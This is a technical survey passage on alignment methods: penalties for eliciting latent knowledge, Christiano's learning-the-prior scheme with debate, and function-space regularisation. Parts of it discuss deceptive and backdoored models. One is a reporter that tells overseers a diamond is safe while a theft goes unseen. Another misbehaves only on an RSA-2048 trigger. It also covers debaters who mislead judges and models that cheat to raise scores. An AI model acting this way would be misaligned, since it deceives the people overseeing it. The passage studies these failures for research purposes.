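Penalising running time fails if the human reasoning needed for the training questions is easy. The simulator's running time is then fixed, while the translator may have to inspect many of the predictor's variables, of which there might be ten trillion. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the one against penalising complexity, because someone might design training questions that are very hard for the simulator and easy for the translator. Questions that are hard for both, such as what an encrypted message contains, would not help.

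"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising the reporter for the computation used to produce each of the predictor's internal values that it reads. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera at noon and steals the diamond at one o'clock, and the video ends at two. If the predictor works through events in order, the translator can stop at one o'clock. The simulator has to continue until two, in case something later in the video reveals the theft.

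But if the tampering is perfect, it is already clear at noon that no viewer will notice a theft, before it is clear whether one will happen. A reporter could stop as soon as it established that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. It would answer "safe" at noon, with less computation than the honest reporter needs.

#### Dependence on the predictor

The report considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. This would penalise a simulator that needs only the video more than a translator, because the simulator works with almost any predictor, while the translator works only with one whose internal variables have particular meanings.

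A bad reporter could avoid this penalty by memorising a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers for any other. Memorising the description takes few bits if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor that simulates physics might have an enormous number of variables but only a few laws, so the penalties on complexity and computation could fail as well.

#### Inconsistency

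Another approach is to compare the reporter's answers across many inputs. For example, two burglaries might be nearly identical except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating a viewer. To avoid detection, a bad reporter would have to make each answer consistent with those it would give on a huge number of other inputs, which might take more computation than answering honestly.

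The counterexample is a reporter that quickly finds a false but consistent account. Christiano and colleagues suspect such an account always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. The computation needed to find it may depend mainly on the checks people can apply. If so, it would stay the same as the predictor grew, and with a large enough predictor, honest reporting would again take more computation than false reporting. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

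The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* later added a penalty for answers that vary too little. A simulator can avoid this penalty by using the predictor's internal state as a random number to choose among stories a viewer would find plausible.

#### How much the counterexamples prove

The aim of this report is to find a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so a counterexample only needs to be possible. The penalties might still work on most real systems despite such counterexamples. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a method meeting this worst-case standard exists.

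The vault example shows that tuning the exchange rate between length and time is not always enough. In the invented comparison of planning models, the honest model took more bits but less time, so a large enough penalty on time favoured it. With a very large predictor, the honest reporter may need both more bits and more time than the human simulator, in which case every positive exchange rate favours the simulator.

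### The cost in capability, and how to test the penalties

Hubinger argues that a strong speed prior would also make models worse at their tasks. His evidence, which *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* quotes, is *double descent*. As a network grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Larger networks need more computation, so choosing the fastest model that fits the data would mean choosing one near the peak.

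This is a serious objection to choosing the *smallest* model that works, but a milder penalty could leave the network well past the peak. According to the essay, some level of penalty would probably do little harm, partly because faster models let developers train on more examples with the same budget. The essay also cites evidence from board games that longer planning brings diminishing returns. But many language models now write out long chains of reasoning before answering because this improves their accuracy, and a penalty on running time would reduce that benefit.

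A penalty on running time is hard to apply during training, because a standard network passes every input through the same number of layers and gradient descent can't gradually shorten the computation. The essay proposes training the network with a few passes per action and adding more only if it performs badly. This limits computation but doesn't penalise it within the limit, so any deception that fits within the limit goes unpenalised.

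Christiano and colleagues mention weight decay as a possible penalty on complexity. In experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues, weight decay had little effect on the spread of unsafe advice. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiments did not involve deception.

The exchange rate between computation and parameters may be measurable with current models. Researchers could compare how much computation a network needs to work out a fact with how many parameters it needs to store it. They could also train a small model to be deceptive, then keep training it while gradually reducing the computation it may use. If the deception disappeared while the model still did its task well, that would support the speed prior. If the model's performance collapsed first, the penalty would be too blunt to be useful, at least for that task.

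## Replacing the network's prior with human judgement

Penalties on a hypothesis's size and running time don't measure whether it is reasonable, but people can often judge that directly. Hardly anyone would believe that an animal is a husky whenever the bottom half of its photograph contains white pixels, even though that rule may be shorter to write down than a description of the breed.

In 2020 Paul Christiano proposed replacing the network's prior with such judgements. He distrusts the network's prior because of his arguments about goal-directed predictors and inaccessible information. He called this proposal *learning the prior*. Beth Barnes, who worked on it with him at OpenAI, calls it *imitative generalisation*.

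### How the scheme works

Let $D$ be a set of questions with known answers, and $D^*$ a set of new questions that people need answered. In Christiano's example, $D$ contains forecasting questions from the last few years and $D^*$ questions about the coming years. The usual method is to train a network on $D$ and run it on $D^*$, so the network's prior determines how it generalises from $D$ to $D^*$.

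If both sets are small, a person can study $D$ and answer $D^*$ without any network. If only $D^*$ is large, a person can answer a random sample of it, and a network can learn from those answers to imitate the person on the rest. The hard case is when $D$ has billions of examples, too many for a person to read.

Christiano proposes compressing the lessons of $D$ into a text $Z$ of background assumptions, which in the simplest version is a few pages long. For forecasting, $Z$ might contain rules for extrapolating trends and estimates of important quantities. People then make two kinds of judgement, neither of which requires looking at more than one example at a time. They judge how plausible $Z$ is before seeing any data, which gives $\text{Prior}(Z)$. They also judge how likely an answer $y$ to a question $x$ would be if $Z$ were true. A network $f(y\mid x,Z)$ learns to imitate the second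 judgement, because people can't make it billions of times.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train $f$ on human predictions for questions from both $D$ and $D^*$, given the current $Z$.
2. Search for the $Z^*$ that maximises
$$\log\text{Prior}(Z)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log f(y\mid x,Z),$$
retraining $f$ as $Z$ changes.
3. Give $Z^*$ to people and have them answer a random sample of $D^*$.
4. Train a network to imitate those answers, and run it on the rest of $D^*$.

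If the answers are independent given $Z$, the quantity in step 2 is the log posterior of $Z$, up to a constant. Without the first term, the search could return a $Z$ that lists the answers in $D$, or any bizarre rule that fits them. Without the second, it would return whatever people find most obvious, even if that was useless for prediction or contradicted the data.

If training works as intended, a lesson from $D$ can influence the predictions of the network $f$ only if $Z$ contains it. Training rewards $f$ for matching what people would predict from $Z$, not for matching the true answers in $D$. For example, if snow predicts huskies but $Z$ doesn't mention snow, using snow would make $f$ match people less well.

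$Z$ can also express uncertainty. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes explains that the search is meant to find the best distribution over hypotheses instead of a single best guess. For example, $Z$ might give a disease's reproduction number as anywhere between 2 and 3. The first term then becomes minus the KL divergence of $Z$ from the human prior. If people began with an even spread from 1 to 9, narrowing it to between 2 and 3 lowers this term by $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits. The search will narrow the range if doing so improves the predictions on $D$ by more than 3 bits in total.

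### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the scheme with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. Every husky in $D$ stands on snow, while some huskies in $D^*$ stand on grass.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $D$ has 1,000 photographs and the only question is whether each shows a husky. Labellers who assume that huskies are large, fluffy, wolf-like dogs give the correct answer a probability of 95% on each photograph. Labellers who assume that a white bottom half means a husky do slightly better, with 96%, because some other breeds also look like wolves. In bits, the two terms of the objective become costs, and the $Z$ with the lowest total wins:

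| Background assumption | Cost of implausibility | Total with 1,000 photographs | Total with 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies are wolf-like dogs | 20 | 94 | 760 |
| A white bottom half means a husky | 60 | 119 | 649 |
| Huskies are wolf-like dogs, and those in this collection usually stand on snow | 40 | 99 | 629 |

With 1,000 photographs, the white-pixel rule fits 15 bits better than the description of the breed, but people find it 40 bits less plausible. Overall, the description of the breed is ahead by 25 bits, or odds of about 30 million to one.

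With enough data, a better fit outweighs the prior. After about 2,650 photographs, the white-pixel rule overtakes the plain description, just as the networks in the digit experiments switched from shape to the watermark. The third assumption avoids this problem by treating the snow as a fact about the collection, so it fits as well as the white-pixel rule but sounds less absurd. Someone who reads it can also recognise a husky in a park, because they know why snow was a useful clue and can disregard it there. The scheme therefore depends on the search finding a sensible explanation for each regularity in the data, including the accidental ones.

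The hospital's prescription network would benefit in the same way. A pharmacologist would find it implausible that the rare drug is safe at ten times the usual limit. A misprint in the handbook would explain the labels equally well, and the pharmacologist might readily believe that instead. People who accepted the misprint as part of $Z^*$ could then judge whether a dose is safe.

### Who does the generalising

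In ordinary training, the network has to generalise from $D$ to $D^*$. In Christiano's scheme, people do this by reading $Z^*$ and applying it to questions from $D^*$. The final network trains on a random sample of these questions and then answers others from $D^*$, so it only has to generalise within one distribution. The oddities of its prior still matter there, but ordinary testing can detect them if they cause frequent mistakes, because people can use $Z^*$ to check any answer.

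People have to make predictions from $Z$, and its score depends on how accurate those predictions are, so $Z$ can't be unrelated to them. A simpler method would be to train a network to predict and explain itself, and to penalise explanations that sound suspicious. But those explanations might have nothing to do with how the network reached its predictions, so a good explanation would be no evidence that the network will generalise well.

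A commenter on Christiano's proposal objected that rare failures would survive training. Suppose people label $N$ questions, the network will later answer $10N$ more, and it gives a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. With $N=10{,}000$, it has about a 90% chance of completing training without a catastrophic answer and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. The questions all come from the same distribution, so the failure doesn't depend on the network detecting that training has ended.

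Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees only good average quality, and that developers would need something else to deal with failures too rare to appear in training. But he replied that the scheme makes this problem approachable. Without it, nobody could tell whether an answer was good or bad, so searching for rare bad answers would be pointless. With $Z^*$, people can recognise bad answers, so developers can search for inputs that produce them, as in adversarial training. He added that the questions in deployment will also drift away from those in training, as they do for any network.

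This is a fair description of what the scheme achieves, but the remaining problem is hard. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists it among open research problems, citing Wu and Hilton (2025), who ask how to estimate the probability of an output too rare to find by random sampling. The scheme also doesn't rule out a deceptive model, which would earn the same reward in training. Networks also search for $Z$, so a network with a malign prior might influence which assumptions people get to consider.

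### Assumptions too long to read

If $Z$ is only a few pages of assumptions, the scheme is limited to roughly human performance. Christiano notes that the result wouldn't even match a person who had practised on $D$ for years. To do better, $Z$ would have to be something like a library, and people would need help to use it.

He suggests two existing methods for supervising powerful AI systems. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judges between them. In *amplification*, a person breaks a hard question into parts, AI assistants answer the parts, and later assistants learn to imitate the combined result. Two debaters could argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, each quoting only the sentences that support its case. The judge wouldn't need to read, or even understand, the rest of the library.

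Debate on its own has trouble with knowledge that comes from long experience. On AXRP, Barnes gives the example of a debater who claims that arguments from energy usually solve physics problems better than arguments from forces, only because they worked better in training. An opponent claims the opposite. In principle, the first debater could report how well its method did on each half of the training data, and the opponent could challenge one half, then half of that half, and so on. With a million problems, about 20 challenges would reduce the dispute to a single problem. But an efficient learner doesn't store its record on every problem, so neither debater could answer the challenges honestly. Imitative generalisation would go over the data once and put the lesson into $Z$, where debaters could later cite it.

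People could also use debate to judge $\text{Prior}(Z)$. One debater might point to a passage that makes $Z$ less plausible, and the other might defend it. These debates would have the usual weaknesses. Barnes describes debaters who make a series of confusing claims about physics that must contain a mistake, but the honest opponent can't find it. She thought this problem made debate considerably less powerful than she and her colleagues had hoped. A debater might also persuade the judge to ignore the rules.

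A very large $Z$ might be too long to write down, so Christiano proposes a second network that produces the parts people ask for. He prefers to organise $Z$ as a tree, in which each part breaks down into slightly simpler parts until a person can read them. If every part divides into ten, twelve levels are enough for a trillion passages, and a reader can reach any of them in twelve steps. This works only if each part faithfully summarises the parts below it.

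### How plausible is a whole library?

A debate about one photograph can ignore most of $Z$, but $\text{Prior}(Z)$ depends on all of it at once. In *Learning the smooth prior*, the DeepMind researcher Geoffrey Irving considers this a serious obstacle. Suppose $Z$ contains four slightly different sentences that describe huskies as wolf-like dogs, and people give each a probability of 90%. The sentences are true or false together, so the probability that all four are true is also about 90%. Adding "tomatoes are usually red", also at 90%, lowers the joint probability to about 81%, because this sentence is independent of the other four.

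Multiplying by 0.9 for every sentence would give a thousand paraphrases of the husky sentence a combined probability of less than $10^{-45}$ instead of about 0.9. Sorting the sentences into groups of paraphrases doesn't solve the problem, because a network that generates statements could produce a gradual series from huskies to tomatoes, with each sentence closely related to the next and no clear boundary between groups.

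People usually cope by considering a few statements at a time. Irving hopes that the probability of the whole $Z$ can be recovered from the probabilities of small groups, an idea he calls the *n-way assumption*. It isn't true in general. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, the statements "the first coin landed heads", "the second coin landed heads" and "the coins match" each have a probability of 1/2. Each pair has a probability of 1/4, and so do all three together. If "the coins differ" replaces "the coins match", the probabilities of the single statements and the pairs stay the same, but the probability of all three together falls to 0.

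Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, suggests a debate over the probability of $Z$. One side claims that it is $10^{-30}$, the product of $10^{-13}$ for the first half and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. The other side claims $10^{-24}$ and disputes the second half. They keep dividing the disputed half until they disagree about a single sentence. Irving objects that the last step still requires judging how likely that sentence is given everything else in the library. A person can do this only if a few other sentences are enough to determine the answer, which is the n-way assumption again. Shah thinks an ordinary debate could handle the last step, but neither he nor Irving can describe what a judge would see.

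Dishonest debaters could exploit the gap. Suppose a quantity has 1,000 possible values, only one of which can be correct. A debater could claim in separate debates that each value has a probability of 1%. Each claim sounds modest, but together they add up to 1,000%. An ordinary debate would cover only a few of the values, so it would miss this. Irving thinks that learning the prior, if it works, would have to include a way of estimating such totals. One way might be to average the debater's probabilities over a sample of the values. An average near 1% would show that the probabilities are about ten times too high.

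The same kind of check could find contradictions between separate conversations. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, without vouching for the economics, in which government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. A system might recommend stimulus to one person and a higher minimum wage to another without contradicting itself in either conversation. Evan Hubinger suggests letting debaters cite what their opponent would have said if asked another question, but this helps only if someone can present the contradiction briefly enough for a human to follow.

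Shah worries that a sufficiently intelligent debater will eventually find an argument that exploits any false assumption. Irving replies that an approximation can be safe if people know how large its errors can get. For example, engineers can prove limits on the rounding error in some computer calculations, and no amount of intelligence will find an input that breaks those limits. Nobody has proved anything similar for the n-way assumption, and Irving says he isn't sure the scheme will work.

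### When the assumptions are another neural network

The other difficulty with text is that some knowledge can't be put into words. Explaining how to recognise a breed is harder than showing examples, and Barnes doubts that anyone could explain everything a network has learned about how proteins fold.

She suggests letting $Z$ be a neural network with notes attached, such as "this unit detects dog ears". People could then rely on the ear detector without understanding how it works. For example, a text written for a blind labeller would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from lists of pixel values, whereas the annotated network's output could indicate pointed ears and a thick coat.

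The notes could be false. Labelling a snow-detecting unit "husky detector" would fit the data equally well. The scheme relies on the human prior to rule out such errors. This could work in Barnes's example, because a person would see that ears, tail and fur contribute nothing to the supposed husky detector. Checking every note this way may be impossible in a large network. The scheme would then depend on whether anyone can find a description of the network that people can understand and that leaves out nothing important. *Interpretability* research, which tries to work out what the parts of trained networks do, faces the same question.

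Christiano has moved towards this version. About a year after the original proposal, he wrote that he expected $Z^*$ to be roughly the same size as an ordinary network's weights, and to look quite a lot like them if the scheme is to compete with ordinary training. Irving also thinks $Z$ will probably end up as the weights of a network. This would remove much of the scheme's appeal, because people can judge whether a few pages of assumptions are plausible far more easily than they can judge a billion numbers.

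### When people's priors are wrong

The scheme replaces the network's prior with a human one, but people are often bad at judging what is plausible in advance. One critic points out that science exists mainly because of this weakness. Defenders reply that science mostly works by collecting data, which the scheme also uses, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the endless theories that fit the data. Nobody has a better prior than people's best judgement with AI assistance. If those people decided the network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

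The reply is reasonable, but it only shows that human judgement is the best prior available, which may not be good enough. If people favour a false $Z$ over the true one, enough data will correct them only if the two make different predictions on $D$. Otherwise, their error carries over to the answers for $D^*$. People would want a better prior for precisely these cases.

*Epistemic states as a potential benign prior* makes a related proposal that doesn't require people to rate every hypothesis. The prior would be a model of what the user believes about logical and empirical facts. The model should be fairly coherent but not perfectly so, because a perfectly coherent believer would be certain of every logical truth, which no real user is. Like a simplicity prior, this prior would still favour hypotheses of limited size. It would also reproduce the user's mistakes.

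### The cost of searching

Gradient descent works on networks because it can calculate how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss. Text can't be changed by tiny amounts in this way, so searching over long texts is much harder. The search is also difficult because $f$ has to remain accurate as $Z$ changes. Checking even 10,000 candidate texts against a million examples would take 10 billion evaluations of $f$.

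Christiano suggests several ways to reduce the cost:

- People could propose texts, or changes to the current one. A network could learn to imitate their proposals, and the search could then take place among that network's internal representations, where gradients are available.
- The network $f$ needs to be accurate only for texts close to the current $Z$.
- People could compare two versions of $Z$ instead of giving each an absolute probability, which is probably easier and works just as well for the search.

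If the search still takes much more compute than ordinary training, developers have a strong reason to train on $D$ directly and accept the network's prior. In 2020, Christiano was fairly optimistic about this part, because he expected researchers to solve well-defined machine learning problems unless they were impossible. He was more cautious about the whole approach, and thought it might fail for basic philosophical reasons. Barnes described it as closer to a research proposal than an algorithm.

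### Later work on readable hypotheses

Language models have made parts of the scheme practical. In 2023 the computer scientist Kevin Ellis had a language model propose hypotheses in English, then reweighted them by a prior and by how well they explained a few examples. He estimated the prior from human data and used the system to predict people's judgements about concepts involving numbers and sets. This resembles Christiano's objective on a small scale, but Ellis aimed to model human learning, and people could easily have read all the data themselves.

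*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* uses a larger search. One language model attempts a task following written instructions. A second model sees the examples, responses and scores, and proposes better instructions. The process repeats and keeps the instructions that score best. The system therefore stores what it learns in text instead of weights, which the paper calls *legible learning*.

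The researchers tried this in three settings where a model could earn a high score by cheating. The resulting instructions described the cheating in plain language. When the researchers deleted those passages before using the instructions, the model behaved better and kept its legitimate improvements.

The instructions correspond to $Z$, and their score to the fit to $D$. The search used no human prior, and people applied their judgement only afterwards, by deleting what they disliked. A language model followed the instructions, so its own prior determined whatever the instructions left unspecified, whereas in Christiano's scheme $f$ would have to imitate a person reading the same text.

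Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) have a more ambitious plan called *Scientist AI*. As AISI describes it, the system would track its uncertainty about natural-language statements, and people would use it for a deliberately limited range of tasks. It would use *GFlowNets*, networks trained to produce each candidate explanation with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the explanation with the highest reward. If three explanations had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a GFlowNet should produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. When the reward is the prior times the likelihood, these probabilities are the Bayesian posterior.

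Learning the prior predicts what a person would conclude after reading $Z^*$, while Scientist AI is meant to reveal what the system itself believes. The second approach would avoid the limits of human reasoning, but people would have to trust that each statement means what it appears to mean. In the example of the guarded diamond, a variable named "the diamond is in the vault" might instead track whether someone watching the video would think it is there.

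Scientist AI also needs a prior, and AISI lists the choice as an open problem. Researchers have to decide what language to write the hypotheses in, and how to keep each one consistent with itself and with the others. AISI refers them to the discussion between Irving, Shah and Hubinger, so assigning probabilities to large sets of related statements remains unsolved here too. It is also hard to check whether a GFlowNet has learned the right proportions, because nobody can easily sample from the correct distribution for comparison.

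No published experiment appears to have tested Christiano's full proposal. A test would need a dataset too large for people to study, a second set of questions from a different distribution whose answers the experimenters know, and human ratings of competing background texts. The researchers could then compare the scheme with a network trained directly on the first dataset. They could start with photographs of birds on land and water. Christiano suggests that researchers studying only the search could treat the human as a source of reasonable priors, so a language model might stand in for the human raters at first. That experiment would show whether anyone can find a good $Z$ with acceptable resources, but it would not test whether human priors are reliable.

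## Regularising toward a prior over functions

Christiano's scheme requires people to find background assumptions that explain the data. If someone can already specify how the network should behave on new inputs, engineers can take a more direct approach and penalise the network during training for outputs that are improbable under a chosen prior, even on unlabelled inputs.

### The trouble with penalising weights

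A network with a single ReLU unit outputs $a\max(0,wx)$. The weights $(w,a)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function, but their squared norms are 2 and 100.01. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior on the weights, and with a variance of 1 this prior gives the first setting about $2\times10^{21}$ times the density of the second. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ have the same norm, but their outputs have opposite signs. A penalty on the size of the weights therefore can't express the belief that the output is never negative.

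Weight decay favours some functions over others. When a unit's slope is the product of two weights, the smallest penalty for a slope of size $s$ is $2s$, reached when both weights have size $\sqrt s$, so weight decay favours shallow slopes. This is easy to work out for one unit but not for a network with millions of weights. Cinquin and Bamler (2024) note in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence* that people often choose the standard Gaussian prior because it makes the calculations tractable, not because it expresses what they believe.

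The implied preference also changes with the size of the network. In *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019) fitted networks of several sizes to 20 points on the curve $y=x^3$. The predictions changed drastically with network size when the prior was over weights, but the larger networks all made similar predictions when it was over functions.

### Penalising outputs instead

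*Function-space regularisation* fits the data while penalising the KL divergence between the network's outputs and a chosen prior's outputs at selected inputs, called *context points* or measurement points. In the Bayesian version, the weights are random, so the network defines a distribution $q$ over functions. If $p$ is the prior, $y$ the training labels and $X$ the context points, training maximises

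$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y\mid f)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q_X\,\|\,p_X\big),$$

where $q_X$ and $p_X$ are the distributions of the outputs at $X$. The usual choice of $p$ is a Gaussian process, whose *kernel* is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated.

Suppose that under the prior, the output at a context point far from the data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the network's output there has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is 6.3 nats. If the mean is 0 but the standard deviation is still 0.1, the penalty is 1.8 nats, because the standard deviation is smaller than the prior's and there is no nearby data to justify the difference.

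Correlations can express much more specific beliefs. Suppose a prior describes functions that repeat with a known period, and two context points lie exactly one period apart, so their outputs have a correlation of 0.99. The penalty is then about 0.5 nats for outputs of 1 and 1, but 100 nats for outputs of 1 and −1, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

Sun and colleagues train the network as follows:

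1. Choose a prior. For a Gaussian process, fit the kernel's settings to some of the training data, then fix them.
2. Take a batch of training examples and add random context points from the region where predictions matter.
3. Draw several sets of weights from the network's current distribution and compute the outputs at all these points.
4. Use these samples to estimate how a small change in the distribution would affect the fit and the KL divergence.
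5. Adjust the distribution, and repeat with new points.

Step 4 is difficult because there is no formula for the density of a network's outputs. The team used a *Stein gradient estimator*, which estimates the slope of the log density from samples alone.

In one test, a ReLU network was trained on 20 noisy points from a sine wave, all at inputs between −2 and 2. With a periodic prior, the network continued the wave beyond the data, much as the exact Gaussian process did, though with slightly too little uncertainty. With a standard prior over weights, it couldn't fit the training points. ReLU networks have no built-in tendency to repeat, so the continuation must have come from the prior. The context points ranged from −5 to 5, so the penalty acted directly on the region beyond the data.

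Later methods made the approach simpler. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* keeps the prior over weights but tunes it until random networks behave like draws from a chosen Gaussian process. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, train a single ordinary network with the penalty

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_k f_k^{\top}K^{-1}f_k+\frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\|\theta\|^2 .$$

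Here $f_k$ is the vector of the network's $k$-th output at the context points, $\theta$ is the weights, and $\tau_f$ and $\tau_\theta$ set the strength of the two terms. The matrix $K$ is computed from the internal features of a pretrained or randomly initialised network. The first term is, up to a constant, the negative log density of the outputs under a Gaussian prior, not a KL divergence. It favours similar outputs for inputs with similar features, and outputs near zero, which make a classifier's predictions uncertain.

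### What the context points contribute

Sun and colleagues first chose the context points that maximised the KL divergence, in line with the theory, but the network generalised badly. Such points tend to lie near the training data, where a well-fitted network differs most from the prior, so nothing encouraged the network to follow the prior elsewhere. Random points from a wider region worked better.

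Rudner and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They tested whether the classifier was less certain about photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, than about ordinary test images. Their score was the probability that it was less certain about a randomly chosen house number than about a randomly chosen ordinary test image.

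| Context points | Score |
|---|---|
| None (weight penalty only) | 93.0% |
| Training images | 92.1% |
| Distorted training images | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other objects) | 99.4% |

The function-space penalty did no better than weight decay when the training images served as context points. The improvement came from context points outside the training set, and it was larger when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the training data, the score rose from 66.2% to 95.9% and accuracy from 72.7% to 78.3%.

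Some of the other results are less impressive. A clothing classifier scored 99.9%, but this may be partly because its context points, which were handwritten Japanese characters, resembled the unfamiliar test images, which were handwritten digits. On a newly collected test set similar to CIFAR-10, the CIFAR-10 classifier was slightly less accurate than one trained with weight decay (86.8% against 88.0%), although its confidence matched its accuracy better.

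The hospital could apply this method to its prescription network by adding unlabelled prescriptions for newborns as context points, with a prior that makes predictions on them uncertain, and referring every uncertain case to a pharmacist. This might prevent the network from approving adult doses for newborns. It would not correct the errors caused by the misprint, because the training labels mark those overdoses as approved, and a network that fits the labels will approve them with high confidence.

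Recent applications also rely on knowing which inputs matter. *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains a network to predict how ships move. It applies a smoothness prior to the network's rule of motion at a fixed set of points, which should represent the positions and speeds that ships typically reach. It also penalises the weights separately.

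### When the divergence is infinite

Sun and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum of the KL divergences between their marginals at finite sets of context points. Adding points to a set can therefore only bring the penalty closer to the true value, but that value is often infinite.

The KL divergence from a Gaussian process prior to a distribution over functions can be infinite even when those functions closely resemble typical draws from the prior. Random straight lines are an example. At the inputs 0, 1 and 2, the middle output of a line is exactly the average of the other two. This equality has probability one for a random line and zero for an ordinary Gaussian process. The divergence involves the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, so it is infinite. A network with a million weights has the same problem when it is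 compared with the prior at more than a million context points.

In *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) proved that the KL divergence is infinite for networks with any of the common activation functions if the prior is a *non-degenerate* Gaussian process, one that can't be written with finitely many random coefficients. It is also infinite between two one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of different widths whose weights have ordinary continuous distributions. They stress that a network can still approximate a Gaussian process well, but that the KL divergence is the wrong way to measure the approximation.

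The problem has three common workarounds, each with a drawback. One is to estimate the divergence at a limited number of context points. Burt and colleagues tested this on a regression problem with 20 weights and 40 noisy examples, where they could calculate the exact answer. All the approximate methods overfitted, because a finite set of points understates the divergence. Drawing new points at every step worked better than keeping the same ones.

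Another option is to take the prior from a network with the same architecture. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) explains that the divergence between the distributions over functions then can't exceed the divergence between the distributions over weights, which is usually finite. But as Cinquin and Bamler object, this brings back the original difficulty of expressing beliefs as a distribution over weights.

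Cinquin and Bamler instead add a small variance $\gamma$ to both distributions in every direction, which makes the divergence finite for any pair of Gaussian distributions on the function space. To apply this to a network, they approximate its outputs as linear in the weights. They use $M$ context points to estimate the divergence, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$. However, the penalty depends on $\gamma$. In a direction where the prior has a variance of 1 and the network can't vary at all, the penalty is 1.8 nats for $\gamma=0.01$, 4.1 for $\gamma=0.0001$ and 6.4 for $\gamma=0.000001$.

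Other simplifications discard part of the prior. *Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference via Gaussian Mixture Approximation* (2025) describes a method for learning several tasks in turn. To save computation, the method ignores the correlations between context points. In the example of the repeating function, the penalty would then penalise outputs of 1 and −1 no more than outputs of 1 and 1, so it would no longer favour repetition.

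The difficulty remains. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) still requires the approximating distributions to be compatible with the prior to keep the divergence finite. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) lists choices that existing methods leave to the engineer, including where to put the context points and how to estimate the densities.

### The most probable function

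Engineers usually want one trained network, not a distribution over networks. The most probable weights, which seem the natural choice, do not necessarily compute the most probable function.

Suppose a network with one weight computes $f(x)=e^{w}x$, and $w$ has a standard Gaussian prior. The most probable weight is 0, which gives a slope of 1. But the slope's probability density peaks at $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. Equal steps in $w$ change the slope less when $w$ is low, so the probability is more concentrated at smaller slopes.

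As Rudner and colleagues recount, David Wolpert derived a correction in 1993. To find the most probable function instead of the most probable weights, one maximises

$$\log p(y\mid f)+\log p(\theta)-\tfrac12\log\det G(\theta),$$

where $G$ measures how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs at the context points. In the one-weight example, before any data arrive, this means maximising $-w^2/2-w$. The maximum is at $w=-1$, which gives the slope of 0.37. The correction requires at least as many outputs at the context points as there are weights, and it is far too expensive for large networks.

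*Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) examines whether to look for the most probable function or the most probable parameters. Choosing the most probable function is still partly arbitrary, because its density depends on how one measures outputs. Recording the logarithm of the slope, for example, moves the peak back to a slope of 1. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior avoids this problem, since the probability that the slope lies between 0.5 and 1 is the same whether one records the slope or its logarithm.

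Researchers are also looking for weight penalties that match a sensible prior over functions. For very wide networks whose internal features hardly change in training, penalising the distance of the weights from their starting values corresponds to a particular Gaussian process prior. *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) derives a counterpart, *geodesic ridge*, for networks that do learn new features. Researchers do not yet know whether the resulting priors are consistent across different subsets of the training data.

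### How far the control reaches

The penalty acts only at the context points. It affects the outputs elsewhere only because the network tends to give similar outputs for nearby inputs. If the network is within $\delta$ of the desired function at a context point, and neither has a slope steeper than $L$, the two can differ by at most $\delta+2Lr$ at a distance $r$ from that point. With $\delta=0.01$, $L=5$ and $r=0.1$, this limit is 1.01, which is useless if the outputs are probabilities, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

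Covering the whole input space densely enough is usually impossible. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, a grid with ten values per pixel has $10^{784}$ points. Real images fill only a tiny part of that space, which is presumably why a few thousand photographs can serve as useful context points. But unusual inputs matter most for safety, and a sample is likely to miss them. A deceptive model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would receive no penalty, because nobody can include those factors in a context point.

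A general preference for smoothness isn't enough to determine how a function behaves outside the training data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) constructs two smooth functions that differ by only about 0.0016 between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, but by roughly 100,000 times as much between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. If the noise in the data has a standard deviation of 0.1, no method can reliably tell them apart without thousands of examples from the first interval. A single context point at $2\pi$ might be enough to choose between them, but only if someone already knows which output to prefer there.

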